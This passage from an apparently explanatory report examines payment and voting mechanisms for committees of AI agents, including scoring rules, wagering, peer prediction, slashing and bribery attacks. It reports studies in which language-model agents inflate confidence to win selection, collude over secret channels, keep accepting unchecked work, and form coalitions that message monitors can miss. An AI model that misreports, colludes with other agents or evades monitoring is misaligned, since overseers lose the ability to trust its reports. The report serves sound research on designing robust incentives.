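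Models may also be able to lie profitably without being inclined to. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, theory predicts that a biased adviser will give only a vague range. When told how many ranges to use, the reasoning models could work out the exact boundaries, and the strongest did so in 84 to 99 percent of messages. They did not use this strategy unprompted, but it would have increased the adviser's own losses in 29 of 32 settings, so avoiding it was usually the more profitable choice. *The Confidence Game* (2026) reports a less reassuring result from a setting where misreporting benefited the agent. An agent that knew its true chance of success told a user how confident it was. Where the best strategy was to overstate low confidence every time, the agent did so about 72 percent of the time. It misjudged how the user would respond, a mistake that a stronger model would make less often.

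Tests that find no successful lies are also hard to interpret because, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out, a search for an attack may fail either because no attack exists or because the search was too weak. Later models may find lies that GPT-5.2 missed when run without reasoning. Better models make manipulable rules less safe, but they should, if anything, make strategyproof rules more reliable, because they are more likely to recognise that lying under those rules cannot help them.

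A designer can measure a committee's exposure to lying without testing any model's skill. For past decisions by ranking, a program like the one in the voting benchmark can try every ballot each member could have cast and count how often changing one member's ballot would have changed the winner. For median scores, the designer can get the same information from the gap between the other members' two middle scores. If that gap is often wide, a selfish member can often get the result it wants just by submitting that result as its score.

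## Can payments make honest reporting the selfish choice?

Strategyproof voting rules let members vote for what they want. To learn what a member believes, a designer can pay it for accuracy. This works only if the payment is highest when the member reports its true belief and the member has nothing larger to gain from a false report.

### Why the Brier score rewards true beliefs

Suppose a member reports a probability r that an answer is correct. Someone later checks the answer, and y is 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was not. The *Brier score*, in one common form, pays

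S = 1 − (r − y)².

If the member's true belief is q, it can expect

q[1 − (r − 1)²] + (1 − q)[1 − r²] = 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when r = q. A member that believes the answer is 70 percent likely to be correct has an expected payment of 0.79 if it reports 70 percent and 0.75 if it reports 90 percent. In general, misstating a belief by d lowers the expected payment by d².

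A payment rule is called a *proper scoring rule* if a member maximizes its expected payment by reporting its true belief. Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. Suppose a member believes a claim is 70 percent likely to be true and is paid 1 − |r − y|, where r is the probability it reports and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The member can expect 0.58 by reporting 70 percent and 0.70 by reporting 100 percent, so it gains by exaggerating.

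### When the report also decides who is selected

Committees often use stated confidence to choose whose answer counts. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, show that the Brier score then stops working. Suppose a member's honest report falls just short of the cut-off, and overstating by d would get it over. Being selected brings a benefit b, such as influence or more work. If the designer multiplies the Brier score by a weight η, overstating pays whenever

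b > ηd².

With a weight of 1, d = 0.1 and b = 0.05, the member loses 0.01 on the score and gains 0.05 from selection. A weight of 5 would remove this profit, but removing it for a member only 0.01 short of the cut-off would take a weight of 500. The gap can be even smaller, so no fixed weight is always enough.

Zhou and colleagues propose the *Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism*, which pays each agent

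−G − p + (z/ε)(xy + ηS).

- G is the agent's benefit from selection. Subtracting it cancels the direct reward for being chosen.
- p is the *pivot charge*, the value the other agents lose because this agent takes part. The designer finds it by working out the best selection without the agent, using the others' reports.
- z is 1 if the designer audits the agent's answer and 0 otherwise, and ε is the probability of an audit. Dividing by ε makes up for the missing audits, so an agent audited 30 percent of the time gets 3.33 times the payment when an audit happens.
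- x is the value of the place the agent wins, which it receives if its answer proves correct.
- ηS is the weighted Brier score.

Suppose three agents compete for one place worth x = 1, and selection brings a benefit of 0.05. A believes its answer has a 0.60 chance of being correct, while B reports 0.69 and C reports 0.40. If A is honest, B wins the place. If A reports 0.70, A wins but pays a pivot charge of 0.69, because without A the others could have produced 0.69 and now they produce nothing. A's expected credit for a correct answer is only 0.60. The table shows A's expected payoff with η = 1, including the benefit of selection.

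| Payment | A reports 0.60 | A reports 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score only | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Brier score, with the selection benefit cancelled | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | 0.76 | 0.66 |

Cancelling the benefit is enough to make honesty the better choice. Zhou and colleagues take this simpler payment, called *compensated proper scoring*, from a 2011 paper by Boutilier. With the pivot charge and the credit, A loses 0.10 by lying instead of 0.01, because A also bears the loss from replacing a better answer with a worse one.

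The Brier score is still necessary. Without it, A would do equally well with any report below 0.69, since B would win in every case. With all the terms in place, Zhou and colleagues prove that an agent does best only by reporting its true belief, whatever the others report. The proof assumes that agents act alone, care only about the current round and are indifferent to risk.

The last assumption matters because rare audits make payments erratic. At an audit rate of 10 percent, the variance of payments was 15 times as high as under full auditing in one test and 30 times as high in another, and more than half of the rounds had no audit. The designer must also be able to audit answers that lost, which is hard if nobody acts on them.

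### How models responded to selection incentives

Zhou and colleagues tested whether language models inflate their confidence by having six agents offer documents for 200 web searches. The agents ran on two sizes of Qwen3 and on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the two agents that reported the highest confidence won a place. Each model first reported its confidence with no payoff at stake, then again under a stated payoff. As a control, the researchers also asked a second time with no payoff.

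When the prompt rewarded only selection, reported confidence rose by 0.218 compared with the control, and 95.8 percent of the agents that had been below the cut-off reported enough confidence to pass it. Adding a Brier payment reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6 percent of those agents still passed.

This test did not include the two payments that cancel the selection benefit. Zhou and colleagues tested those payments on language models only in a setup where a calculator listed the expected payoff of every allowed report before the model chose one.

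| Measure | Brier score only | Compensated score | Audited Pivot Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from original confidence | 0.325 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Agents that crossed the cut-off | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Same selection as with honest reports | 0% | 92.5% | 85.5% |
| Reports that maximised the agent's payoff | 78.3% | 93.7% | 86.7% |

The simpler compensated score did better on every measure except the second. Its 7-point lead in matching the honest selection is unlikely to be due to chance. Audited Pivot Scoring also gave slightly more accurate probabilities, with an average squared error of 0.403 versus 0.412.

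Honest reporting was easy to choose in this test because the list included the model's original confidence and the model only had to pick the highest payoff. The results show that models mostly follow payoffs they can read from a table, but not that they could work out the pivot charge themselves. Under the plain Brier payment, more agents crossed the cut-off with the calculator than without it, which suggests that agents better at calculating will exploit a faulty payment more fully.

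The case for Audited Pivot Scoring, the more complicated mechanism, rests on simulations in which a program chose the reports. When the program calculated payoffs exactly, its reports were perfectly honest under both payments. When Zhou and colleagues added random errors to the calculated payoffs, the selection changed in 18.6 percent of cases under the compensated score and 11.2 percent under Audited Pivot Scoring, where lies that change the selection cost more. Giving the compensated score about eight times the weight removed this difference, but it also multiplied by 64 the variance that audits add to the score payments. But when language models chose the reports, they chose the best one less often under Audited Pivot Scoring.

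Honest reports also don't guarantee a good selection. When the agents discussed their beliefs before reporting, the average squared error of those beliefs fell from 0.414 to 0.198. But the documents selected using the new beliefs scored worse on a standard measure of search quality, at 0.364 instead of 0.453. A payment for honesty preserves whatever ranking the agents' beliefs imply, even a poor one.

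### Wagers as voting weights

A cut-off invites lying because a tiny change in a report can bring a large gain. A committee can avoid the cut-off by using everyone's forecast and giving more weight to some than to others. In WALLA, a system that Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, designed for language models, each model submits a prediction and a wager. The committee's forecast is the average prediction, weighted by the wagers. Once the outcome is known, each model receives

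w(s − b − cw),

where w is its wager, s its Brier score, b a benchmark based on the other models' scores and c a constant set by the designer.

The model's own report does not affect b, so for any positive wager its best prediction is its true belief. Let A be the amount by which the model expects to beat the benchmark. Its expected payout is wA − cw², which is highest at w = A/(2c). If A is zero or less, the best wager is zero. With c = 0.5, a model that expects to beat the benchmark by 0.2 should wager 0.2, for an expected payout of 0.02. If it wagers 0.4 to gain more influence, its expected payout falls to zero.

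One version of WALLA uses the average of the others' scores as the benchmark, which lets a model profit even if it has no information about the outcome. Suppose two other models place equal wagers, one on a probability of 0 and the other on 1. One will score 1 and the other 0, so the benchmark is 0.5. A third model that reports 0.5 scores 0.75 whatever happens, and any wager below 0.5 earns it a sure profit. In the second version, the benchmark is the score of the others' average prediction. That average is 0.5, which also scores 0.75, so a model that copies it earns nothing even before the charge on its wager. The drawback is that a model's expected payout can now rise when a rival's prediction improves.

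The designer may have to subsidise either version. With c = 0.5 and Brier scores between 0 and 1, its loss is at most 0.5 points per question, no matter how many models take part.

Luo and colleagues tested WALLA by training a small network for each model to set wagers from past payouts. In one test, four copies of a medical model answered biomedical questions, and one randomly chosen copy also saw a relevant abstract. Equal weighting was right 71.7 percent of the time, and the first version of WALLA was right 87.0 percent of the time. With eight copies, the figures were 67.2 and 87.1 percent. The copies had learned to wager much more when they had the abstract. WALLA gained less with four different models and no private information, scoring 86.8 percent on a general-knowledge test where the best single model scored 87.2 percent.

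These tests provide little evidence about honesty, because Luo and colleagues froze the models' predictions and trained only the wagers. The models did not wager fully selfishly either. On the general-knowledge test, all four lost money on average, although each could have avoided any loss by wagering nothing. Two of them lost clearly more than chance would explain.

### Paying members to agree

The Brier score and WALLA both need someone to find out the right answer eventually. When nobody can, the designer can pay members for agreeing with one another, which is called *peer prediction*. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two agents labelling images as cats or tigers. Half the images show cats, and an agent that looks at an image identifies the animal correctly 90 percent of the time. Each agent gets 1 point if the labels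 match and loses 1 if they differ, and looking takes effort worth 0.1 points.

Suppose the second agent looks and reports honestly. If the first does too, their labels match when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The first agent's expected payoff is then 0.82 − 0.18 − 0.1 = 0.54. Its expected payoff is −0.74 if it reports the opposite of what it sees and 0 if it doesn't look, so honest work is an equilibrium.

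It is also an equilibrium for both agents to always answer "cat". Their answers always match, so each earns 1 point without looking, and an agent that switched to "tiger" would lose a point. This earns them nearly twice as much as honesty and gives the designer no information. Language models could reach such an equilibrium without exchanging messages, especially if every agent runs the same model and that model has a default answer.

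Honesty can also stop being an equilibrium when one category is much more common. If 95 percent of the images show cats, an honest partner will answer "cat" 86 percent of the time. Always answering "cat" then earns 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72, while honest work still earns 0.54.

The designer can repair this by making the payment depend on the label:

| | Partner reports "cat" | Partner reports "tiger" |
|---|---|---|
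| **Agent reports "cat"** | 0.7 | −4.3 |
| **Agent reports "tiger"** | −0.7 | 4.3 |

The repair restores the honest equilibrium but makes an uninformative one even more attractive. Against an honest partner, an agent that always gives the same label now earns zero on average, while one that works honestly earns about 0.20 after the cost of looking. If both agents always answer "tiger", however, each earns 4.3.

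Some mechanisms avoid this by comparing answers to several questions. Han and colleagues mention one, by Shnayder and others, that makes the truthful equilibrium at least as profitable as any other. The basic idea is to reward agreement on the same question and subtract agreement on different questions. Agents that always answer "cat" then earn 1 − 1 = 0, while honest agents earn 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32 in the balanced case, before the cost of looking. However, the payments stay the same if every agent consistently swaps the two labels, and a designer with no prior knowledge of the answers cannot detect the swap.

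Peer payments also penalise a member that is better informed than the others. If a member finds evidence that the others have probably missed, it expects them to give the same wrong answer and earns more by giving that answer too. This would be a serious weakness in panels like Kohli's, whose members often made the same mistakes.

### Learning how much to pay

The payments needed in the cats and tigers example depend on how accurate the agents are and how common each label is. In the balanced case with 90 percent accuracy, the smallest payments that keep agents working are 5/32 of a point for a match and −5/32 for a mismatch. An honest agent then expects 0.64 × 5/32 = 0.1 points, exactly the cost of looking. If the agents are only 80 percent accurate, they expect about 0.056 points from the same payments and have no reason to look. Payments of 1 and −1 would keep them working at any accuracy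 above about 66 percent, but at 90 percent accuracy the designer would pay 6.4 times as much as necessary.

Han and colleagues propose a mechanism that learns how much to pay agents. At first, the designer buys correct answers from an outside expert and pays agents for matching them. The designer uses the agents' reports from this phase to estimate how often different pairs of labels occur together. The designer then switches to peer payments, with a safety margin large enough to cover errors in these estimates, and reduces the margin as more reports come in. Over T rounds, the total overpayment grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the average overpayment per round shrinks towards zero. Han and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can do better in every case.

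In 1,000 simulations of a million rounds each, with three agents, lying or laziness would never have paid better than honesty. The simulated agents were programmed to be truthful, though, so they could not have exploited a mistake in the payments. The first phase alone took about 100,000 rounds of verified answers, far more than most committees could obtain. The guarantee also assumes that agents care only about the current round. A selfish member that plans ahead might distort its early reports to raise its later payments, corrupting the estimates used to set everyone's payments.

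### Slashing

*Slashing* means taking some or all of a member's deposit when the member is wrong, as YODA does. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses slashing in a system where programs, language models and people check the reasoning of other language models. The system splits the reasoning into segments, and several auditors vote on each one. The paper sets out the payments for human auditors, but the same rule could apply to AI agents.

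An auditor earns R for a correct vote. For an incorrect vote it loses P with probability p, and otherwise gets nothing. If an honest auditor is wrong with probability e, its expected payoff per segment is

(1 − e)R − epP.

With R = 6, P = 8, e = 0.3 and p = 0.5, this is 4.2 − 1.2 = 3.0. A malicious auditor that always votes incorrectly can expect −0.5 × 8 = −4.0.

Like the deposits in YODA, these payments can reward blind approval, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. They estimate that 70 to 85 percent of reasoning segments are correct, so an auditor that approves everything earns 3.0 to 4.5 points per segment, compared with 3.0 for honest work.

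One suggested remedy is to plant segments with known errors. If 85 percent of ordinary segments are correct and honest auditors are still right 70 percent of the time, planted errors would have to make up about 18 percent of all segments before blind approval earned less than honest voting. The cost of checking would raise that share, and a larger penalty for approving planted errors would lower it.

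Slashing also has to deter a member with a private interest in one segment. If such a member votes against its own judgement, which is right 70 percent of the time, its expected payoff falls from 3.0 to −1.0, so it will vote falsely if doing so brings more than 4 points from elsewhere. In TRUST, the probability of slashing also falls as an auditor's reputation rises, from 0.5 to 0.2 in this example, so the members with the best records face the weakest immediate penalty. An auditor with a perfect record would immediately lose only about 3 points by voting falsely, although its reputation would suffer afterwards.

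When Huang and colleagues flipped 20 percent of the votes at random, TRUST's accuracy fell from 72.4 to 63.4 percent, while the accuracy of a majority vote among language models fell from 68.7 to 61.4 percent. Since the flips did not depend on payoffs, the test does not show whether slashing would have prevented them.

### Do payments change what AI agents do?

All these schemes assume that members respond to payoffs. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested a simple version of this assumption with groups of language models that debated questions for two rounds. Many models abandoned correct answers after reading other models' reasoning. Earlier survey research had found that people give less partisan answers to factual questions when paid for correct answers, so Wynn and colleagues told each model that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and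 0 for an incorrect one, and that its goal was to maximise its total payoff.

The stated payoff did not significantly reduce how often models switched from correct to incorrect answers, and in many cases they switched more often. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all small and now old, so newer models may respond differently.

The result also doesn't show that these models ignored payoffs, since the promised point would have changed nothing if they were already trying to answer correctly. Payment can make a member report its belief but cannot correct that belief, so a member persuaded by a bad argument will still give the wrong answer.

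Stated payoffs had more effect where models could gain by changing a report without reasoning better. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, a reward for selection was enough to raise stated confidence by 0.218. Penalties also deterred most models in Zaman and colleagues' bargaining task. In Malenfant's game, however, Fable often acted against its payoffs.

Payments may work better if they influence how a developer trains or selects its agents. WALLA's wagering networks were not instructed to be selfish, but they learned to wager more when they had an advantage because they were trained on payouts. An owner who keeps the payments also has a reason to adjust the model's prompt, or replace the model, to earn more. Whether payments will work therefore depends on how the owner responds as well as how the current model does.

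### Benefits the designer cannot cancel

Audited Pivot Scoring cancels the benefit of selection only if the designer knows how large that benefit is. In the three-agent example, A loses 0.10 points by lying. If A's owner gains more than that from another source when A wins the place, lying is the selfish choice. Zhou and colleagues prove that any uncancelled benefit, however small, makes lying profitable for a member close enough to the cut-off.

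They also simulated a designer who misjudges the benefit by 5 percent. When the estimate was exact, Audited Pivot Scoring and the compensated score had both always produced the same selection as honest reports. With the 5 percent error, Audited Pivot Scoring did so in 46.5 percent of cases and the compensated score in about 15 percent. The pivot charge is therefore useful when the benefit is uncertain, but the small error still changed more than half of the selections.

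WALLA has the same weakness. In the earlier example, the model lost 0.02 points on average by raising its wager from 0.2 to 0.4, which is a small loss if its owner has a large stake in the committee's forecast.

The obvious response is to raise the payments until they exceed any outside gain. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, works out when this can succeed. Let γ be the amount a member loses by being dishonest when its report cannot affect how the designer judges it. Let D be its outside interest in the decision, L a measure of how strongly its payment depends on the judgement, and ε the amount by which its own report can shift the probabilities of that judgement. Honesty remains the better choice if

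γ > D + 2Lε.

Multiplying all payments by the same factor raises γ and L but not D. Suppose γ = 1, L = 1, D = 4 and ε = 0.1. The condition fails, since 1 is less than 4 + 0.2. With payments six times as large it holds, since 6 is more than 4 + 1.2. But if ε is 0.6, the last term is 1.2 times γ however large the payments are, so the condition always fails. Larger payments can therefore outweigh a member's outside interest, but not when the member has this much influence over its own evaluation.

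A panel that settles prediction markets can easily give its members influence over their own pay. Suppose it has three members and pays those whose votes match its ruling. When two members disagree, the third member's vote decides the ruling, so the third gets paid however it votes. Comparing each member's vote only with the other two members' votes removes this direct influence, but it gives no clear standard when those two disagree. If the members debate before voting, each can still influence the votes that determine its pay.

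Even with an independent evaluation, a false ruling in a heavily traded market may be worth more to a member's owner than any payment the panel could offer or withhold. It may therefore be cheaper to keep the owners' stakes small. For example, the designer could choose the panel only after trading closes, so that nobody can buy contracts knowing that they control a seat. A trader who already holds contracts could still offer the members a bribe.

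## When do selfish members start to act together?

A bribe or a private agreement to trade votes can turn selfish members with nothing in common into a bloc. Each member joins because it gains, which distinguishes a *coalition* from a coordinated adversary's team. An attacker who owns three seats can make one of them vote at a loss if the other two gain more than it loses, but a selfish member would leave a coalition that required this.

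### The condition for staying

Suppose a panel decides two questions in every round. Member A has a stake in one and member B in the other, and each needs the other's vote to win. They agree that each will vote falsely on the other's question. A win is worth 10 points and a false vote carries an expected penalty of 4, so keeping the deal earns each member 6 points a round. A member that takes its partner's vote but votes honestly itself gets 10 points once. The partner then ends the deal, and both get 0 in every later round.

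Let c be the payoff from keeping the deal, d the payoff from breaking it, and p the payoff in each round after it collapses. Let δ be the chance that the two members meet for another round. Keeping the deal is worth c/(1 − δ) in total, and breaking it is worth d + δp/(1 − δ). A member therefore stays if

δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

Here the threshold for the chance of another round is (10 − 6)/(10 − 0) = 0.4, or 40 percent. At 90 percent, staying in the deal is worth 60 points and cheating is worth 10. At 30 percent, staying is worth only 8.6 points and cheating is still worth 10, so the deal fails.

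A designer can lower δ by drawing a new panel from a large pool for each question. Raising the penalty for a false vote to 8 lowers c to 2, which raises the threshold to 0.8. A reward for betraying the coalition, as in TRAP, raises d. The deal also unravels if both members know which round is the last, because neither has a reason to keep it in that round, and so neither has a reason to keep it in the round before. An attacker who owns both seats would notice only the higher penalty, and would still go ahead as long as the two seats gained in total. (The k-resilience condition leaves this problem out, since it asks whether a joint deviation would pay, not whether the deviators would stick to it.)

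### Collusion that outlasts its reward

Language models don't always follow this logic. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) found that GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 often formed groups that at least one agent had reason to leave. With ordinary prompts, only 41.8 percent of outcomes were stable. A reasoning procedure designed for the task raised the share to 73.2 percent.

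Newer models have shown the opposite problem, staying in an arrangement that no longer benefits them. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's computer code. A rule allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log, but the channel between them was far too short to carry one, so obeying the rule meant rejecting everything. A correct verdict earned 10 points and most work was sound, so accepting earned more points. Cahyono waited until both agents had accepted in two episodes, then changed the conditions. The table shows how often both accepted afterwards.

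| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents told that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stopped and both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty is a weak test of selfishness because it only cancels the 10 points for a correct acceptance. The second row is more informative because the agents knew they had nothing left to gain, and two of the three models still behaved almost as before.

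Cahyono also stopped the reward and replaced one agent of each pair with a fresh copy. The newcomer never accepted, yet the remaining agent still accepted in 56 to 99 percent of its verdicts, depending on the model. A coalition member would have no reason to keep accepting without a willing partner. The behaviour looks more like a habit, or a belief that a summary is good enough. It ended once complete logs could fit through the channel. The agents then read the logs and rejected faulty work about as reliably as fresh agents. Removing a reward for collusion may therefore not be enough if members keep their memories.

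### The P + epsilon attack

A briber can create a bloc among members that never communicate. In *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes Andrew Miller's idea for doing this at no cost. The attack targets a panel that pays its members a sum P for voting with the majority, and epsilon is the small amount the bribe adds to P.

Suppose each of nine members earns 10 points if it votes with the majority. A briber promises 11 points to any member that votes falsely and ends up in the minority.

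| | Most others vote honestly | Most others vote falsely |
|---|---|---|
| **Member votes honestly** | 10 | 0 |
| **Member votes falsely** | 11 | 10 |

Voting falsely pays better in both columns. If the other eight split evenly, the member decides the ruling and gets 10 points either way. Voting falsely is therefore never worse. If all nine members see this, the false answer wins by nine votes to none. Nobody is in the minority, so the briber pays nothing, and the panel pays the members 90 points for a false ruling. An ordinary bribe of 11 points for each of five false votes would have cost the briber 55 points.

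The honest vote can still win in one equilibrium, where exactly five members vote honestly and four falsely. Each honest member is decisive and gains nothing by switching, while the briber has to pay the other four 44 points. But an honest member with any doubt about the exact count does better by voting falsely.

The attack works only if members trust the promise, which a briber could secure with an escrow agent or a blockchain contract that pays out automatically. The briber also needs 44 points in reserve to pay the largest possible minority, and must be able to see how each member voted. Finally, the payoffs in the table must be the only ones that matter. A member that wants the ruling to be correct, or whose owner would lose business if the panel lost its credibility, may turn down one extra point.

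### Raising the price of the bribe

As one reply, Buterin considers letting the next round's voters decide who deserved payment in this round, so that the briber would have to corrupt every later round too. But the briber might only need to pay everyone to vote falsely in one future round, since members who expected that round to be corrupt would have reason to go along with the briber in the rounds before it.

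Larger deposits are a simpler defence. If members in the minority lose a deposit of 50, the briber must promise 61 points instead of 11 and hold 244 in reserve. Paul Sztorc proposed a version in which members stand to lose more the closer the vote is. The briber still pays nothing when the attack succeeds, so deposits only keep out bribers who can't show that they have the money.

Members could also agree to split their votes so that the honest answer narrowly wins and the minority collects the bribe. In the nine-member case, this gives them 94 points in total instead of 90. Buterin points out that each member would then be tempted to vote falsely more often than agreed, and the false answer would win after all.

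Whoever would lose from the false ruling can also offer a bribe for honest votes. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a forum post on this idea, points out that the winning side pays nothing. The contest therefore favours the side that can lock up more money, even if the other side has more at stake.

### Bribing members who care about the result

A committee is easier to bribe when its members are paid to agree with each other, but *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows that a briber can capture a committee almost for free even without such payments. Suppose three neighbours vote on whether to sell their shared green to a developer, and each would lose the equivalent of 100 points from the sale. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for a yes vote, plus 100 points if that vote is decisive. Each neighbour is then a penny better off voting yes, however the others vote. When all three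 vote yes, no single vote is decisive, so the developer pays only three pennies.

A neighbour whose vote isn't decisive gains a penny by voting yes, and one whose vote is decisive gets full compensation, so all three vote yes. With three yes votes, none is decisive, and the developer pays only three pennies for a decision that leaves the neighbours 300 points worse off. The same method works for a committee of any size, under any majority rule short of unanimity. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) similarly argues that bribing a majority on a blockchain is cheap if each participant barely affects the outcome and others bear most of the harm.

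Dal Bó then works out what raises the price:

- *Simpler bribes.* If the developer can reward only a yes vote, or only a yes result, being sure of success costs about 200 points, enough to compensate two neighbours in full.
- *A cost for the vote itself.* If a yes vote costs a neighbour 20 points whatever the result, the developer has to cover this for all three and pays 60. Slashing has this effect if the designer can identify false votes without relying on the ruling.
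- *A prior vote on the rules.* If the members can first vote in secret to require unanimity, the free bribe fails, because they would switch and make every vote decisive. This suits a committee with a safe default, such as not selling. On a panel that has to answer YES or NO, whichever answer wins by default would need only one bribed vote.

Secret ballots force the briber to use simpler bribes, which reward the ruling instead of individual votes. When votes are public, a promise of 1 point for a false vote is worth 1 point to the member. *B-Privacy* (2025) calculates that if only the ruling is public, the promise is worth 1 point multiplied by the chance that the member's vote changes the ruling. In the nine-voter committee with eight honest colleagues, that chance is 4.6 percent, so the briber would have to offer about 22 times as much. However, secrecy stops the designer from penalising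 individual votes. It is also hard to enforce for AI agents, because an owner can let the briber watch the model vote or even write its prompt. If the briber writes the prompt, the member is part of a coordinated adversary.

### Who takes the bribe?

The attack has been tried on human jurors. Kleros runs an online court in which jurors stake deposits and earn money by voting with the majority. In a pilot, attackers submitted pictures of cats and used automatic contracts to bribe jurors to accept them as "doge", a dog from a popular meme. According to Kleros' *Doges On Trial Curated List Observations Part 2*, only 33 of the 163 votes with a guaranteed bribe were cast as the briber wanted.

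Appeals made the attack harder. In one case the bribe worked for two rounds, but the outcome the briber wanted lost by 14 votes to none in a third round, where no bribe was offered. A juror who refuses a bribe that everyone else accepts can also collect all the other jurors' deposits if an appeal overturns the result. With nine jurors and deposits of 10 points, that would be 80 points, so a bribe of 11 would no longer be enough.

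This is limited reassurance about a committee of AI agents. The jurors used just 49 blockchain addresses, and many probably wanted the project to succeed. Some told Kleros that the bribes were too small. Kleros also suspects that understanding the offer took more effort than it was worth, but that effort would be little obstacle for a language model.

Models may refuse for other reasons. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, had language models act as an auditor estimating a figure in a client's accounts. A colleague or the client's finance chief then disputed the estimate without new evidence. The models changed their estimates less when the challenge came with an offer of a career benefit, which they described as a threat to their independence. But a career is worth nothing to a model, so a sensible briber would instead pay its owner, who can change the model's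 instructions without mentioning a bribe.

### Collusion in words and in actions

Agents might also form a coalition without a briber if they can talk in private. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three environments. In *Jira*, agents acting for software engineers divide up tasks. In *Hospital*, departments schedule patients while a "provisioner" moves supplies between them. In *Meeting*, agents arrange meetings. All the agents are supposed to maximise their total reward.

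The measure of harm is *regret*, the reward lost compared with the best possible choice. If the best division of tasks is worth 100 points and the agents achieve 90, the overall regret is 10. Each agent also has its own regret, the extra reward it could have earned by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. *Coalition advantage* is the outsiders' average regret minus the coalition members' average regret. If each outsider missed out on 4 points and each coalition member on 1, the advantage is 3. Separately, a language model scores the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

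In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a secret channel. They gave some pairs no other instruction, and told others in their prompts that they were a secret coalition and had to maximise its *joint reward*, the sum of the two members' rewards. They compared both conditions with groups that had no secret channel, using 19 models.

| | Channel only | Channel and instruction to collude |
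|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 | 15 |
| Models whose collusion score rose by at least 1 | 2 | 15 |

The rise in 11 of the 19 models is weak evidence of unprompted collusion, since chance alone would produce a rise in about half of them. Averaged over all models, the channel clearly raised the collusion score, by 0.51 points, but the change in coalition advantage was indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4.1-mini gained a significant advantage in a follow-up with 50 runs per condition, but Nakamura and colleagues had chosen it for the follow-up because its first result was high. The agents' messages may also be innocent. In one printed as an example of unprompted collusion, an agent announces which task it will take and suggests avoiding duplicates, which a designer would want it to do.

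Claude Sonnet 4.5 coordinated more readily on the secret channel and its collusion score rose, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed terse and its score didn't change. Claude Opus 4.6 had a low coalition advantage in all three environments, even when told to collude. Kimi K2 agents planned to collude but gained little, and passed up better tasks even when they chose first. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper". Across models, more collusive talk did not go with a larger advantage, so a monitor that reads only the messages may flag coalitions that achieve nothing and miss some that succeed.

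A successful coalition can also be hard to detect from the overall result. In *Hospital*, coalitions that included the provisioner and pursued their own reward left overall regret between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as without collusion. Coalitions instructed to sacrifice their own reward to do damage raised regret to between 0.16 and 0.3.

These experiments instruct agents to maximise their joint reward, so they don't test whether selfish members would stay in a coalition. An agent that follows this instruction should accept any loss smaller than its partner's gain, as if one attacker controlled both. To test whether the coalition is stable, an experiment would have to reward each agent only for its own results and give it a chance to betray the other.

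### Copies that act alike

Copies of one model can act together without a deal, a bribe or a message. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked groups of four copies to decide separately whether to take part in an activity. In the main version, the group did best if a third of its members took part. The prompts also contained an irrelevant identifier, a long string of digits and letters. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to treat it as a number and take part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range.

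Copies with different identifiers therefore made different choices. When all four had the same identifier, 91 percent of the Sol groups and 88 percent of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with the 19 and 22 percent expected if the copies had chosen independently. Even when the prompt told each copy to choose at random and independently of the others, 61 percent of the Sol groups and 69 percent of the Gemini groups were unanimous.

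Such a group is not a coalition, because no copy cooperates in order to gain from it. The copies have no deal to betray, so rewarding betrayal or making future meetings less likely would not change their behavior. Their errors are also correlated, so they don't cancel out in a vote. Suppose five members each check only half of all cases to save effort. If each member chooses cases at random and independently, about 3 percent of the cases go unchecked. But if the members are copies that all base the choice on the case number, they all skip the same half.

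Giving each copy its own random number largely solves this problem, since the models almost always followed such numbers. Switching to another model may not solve it, because Sol and the Gemini models made the same choice for more than 90 percent of identifiers in one comparison, against the 53 percent expected if they had chosen independently.

Shared mistakes, like those in Kohli's panel, are harder to remove, and better models may share more of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when they come from different developers. Some of these shared errors may occur because hard questions mislead every model. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how much agreement remains unexplained depends on how one assumes independent models would behave.

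Selfish members are also more dangerous when they are copies of each other. In the vote-trading example, two unrelated members should both cheat in a round they know is the last. Two copies with mirror-image prompts are likely to make the same choice. If they realise this, each can expect 6 points from keeping the deal and 0 from breaking it, so they might keep it even with no future rounds. Copying also helps a briber, because an offer that works on one copy in private will probably work on the rest.

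## Can a committee tolerate more corrupted members if it knows what they want?

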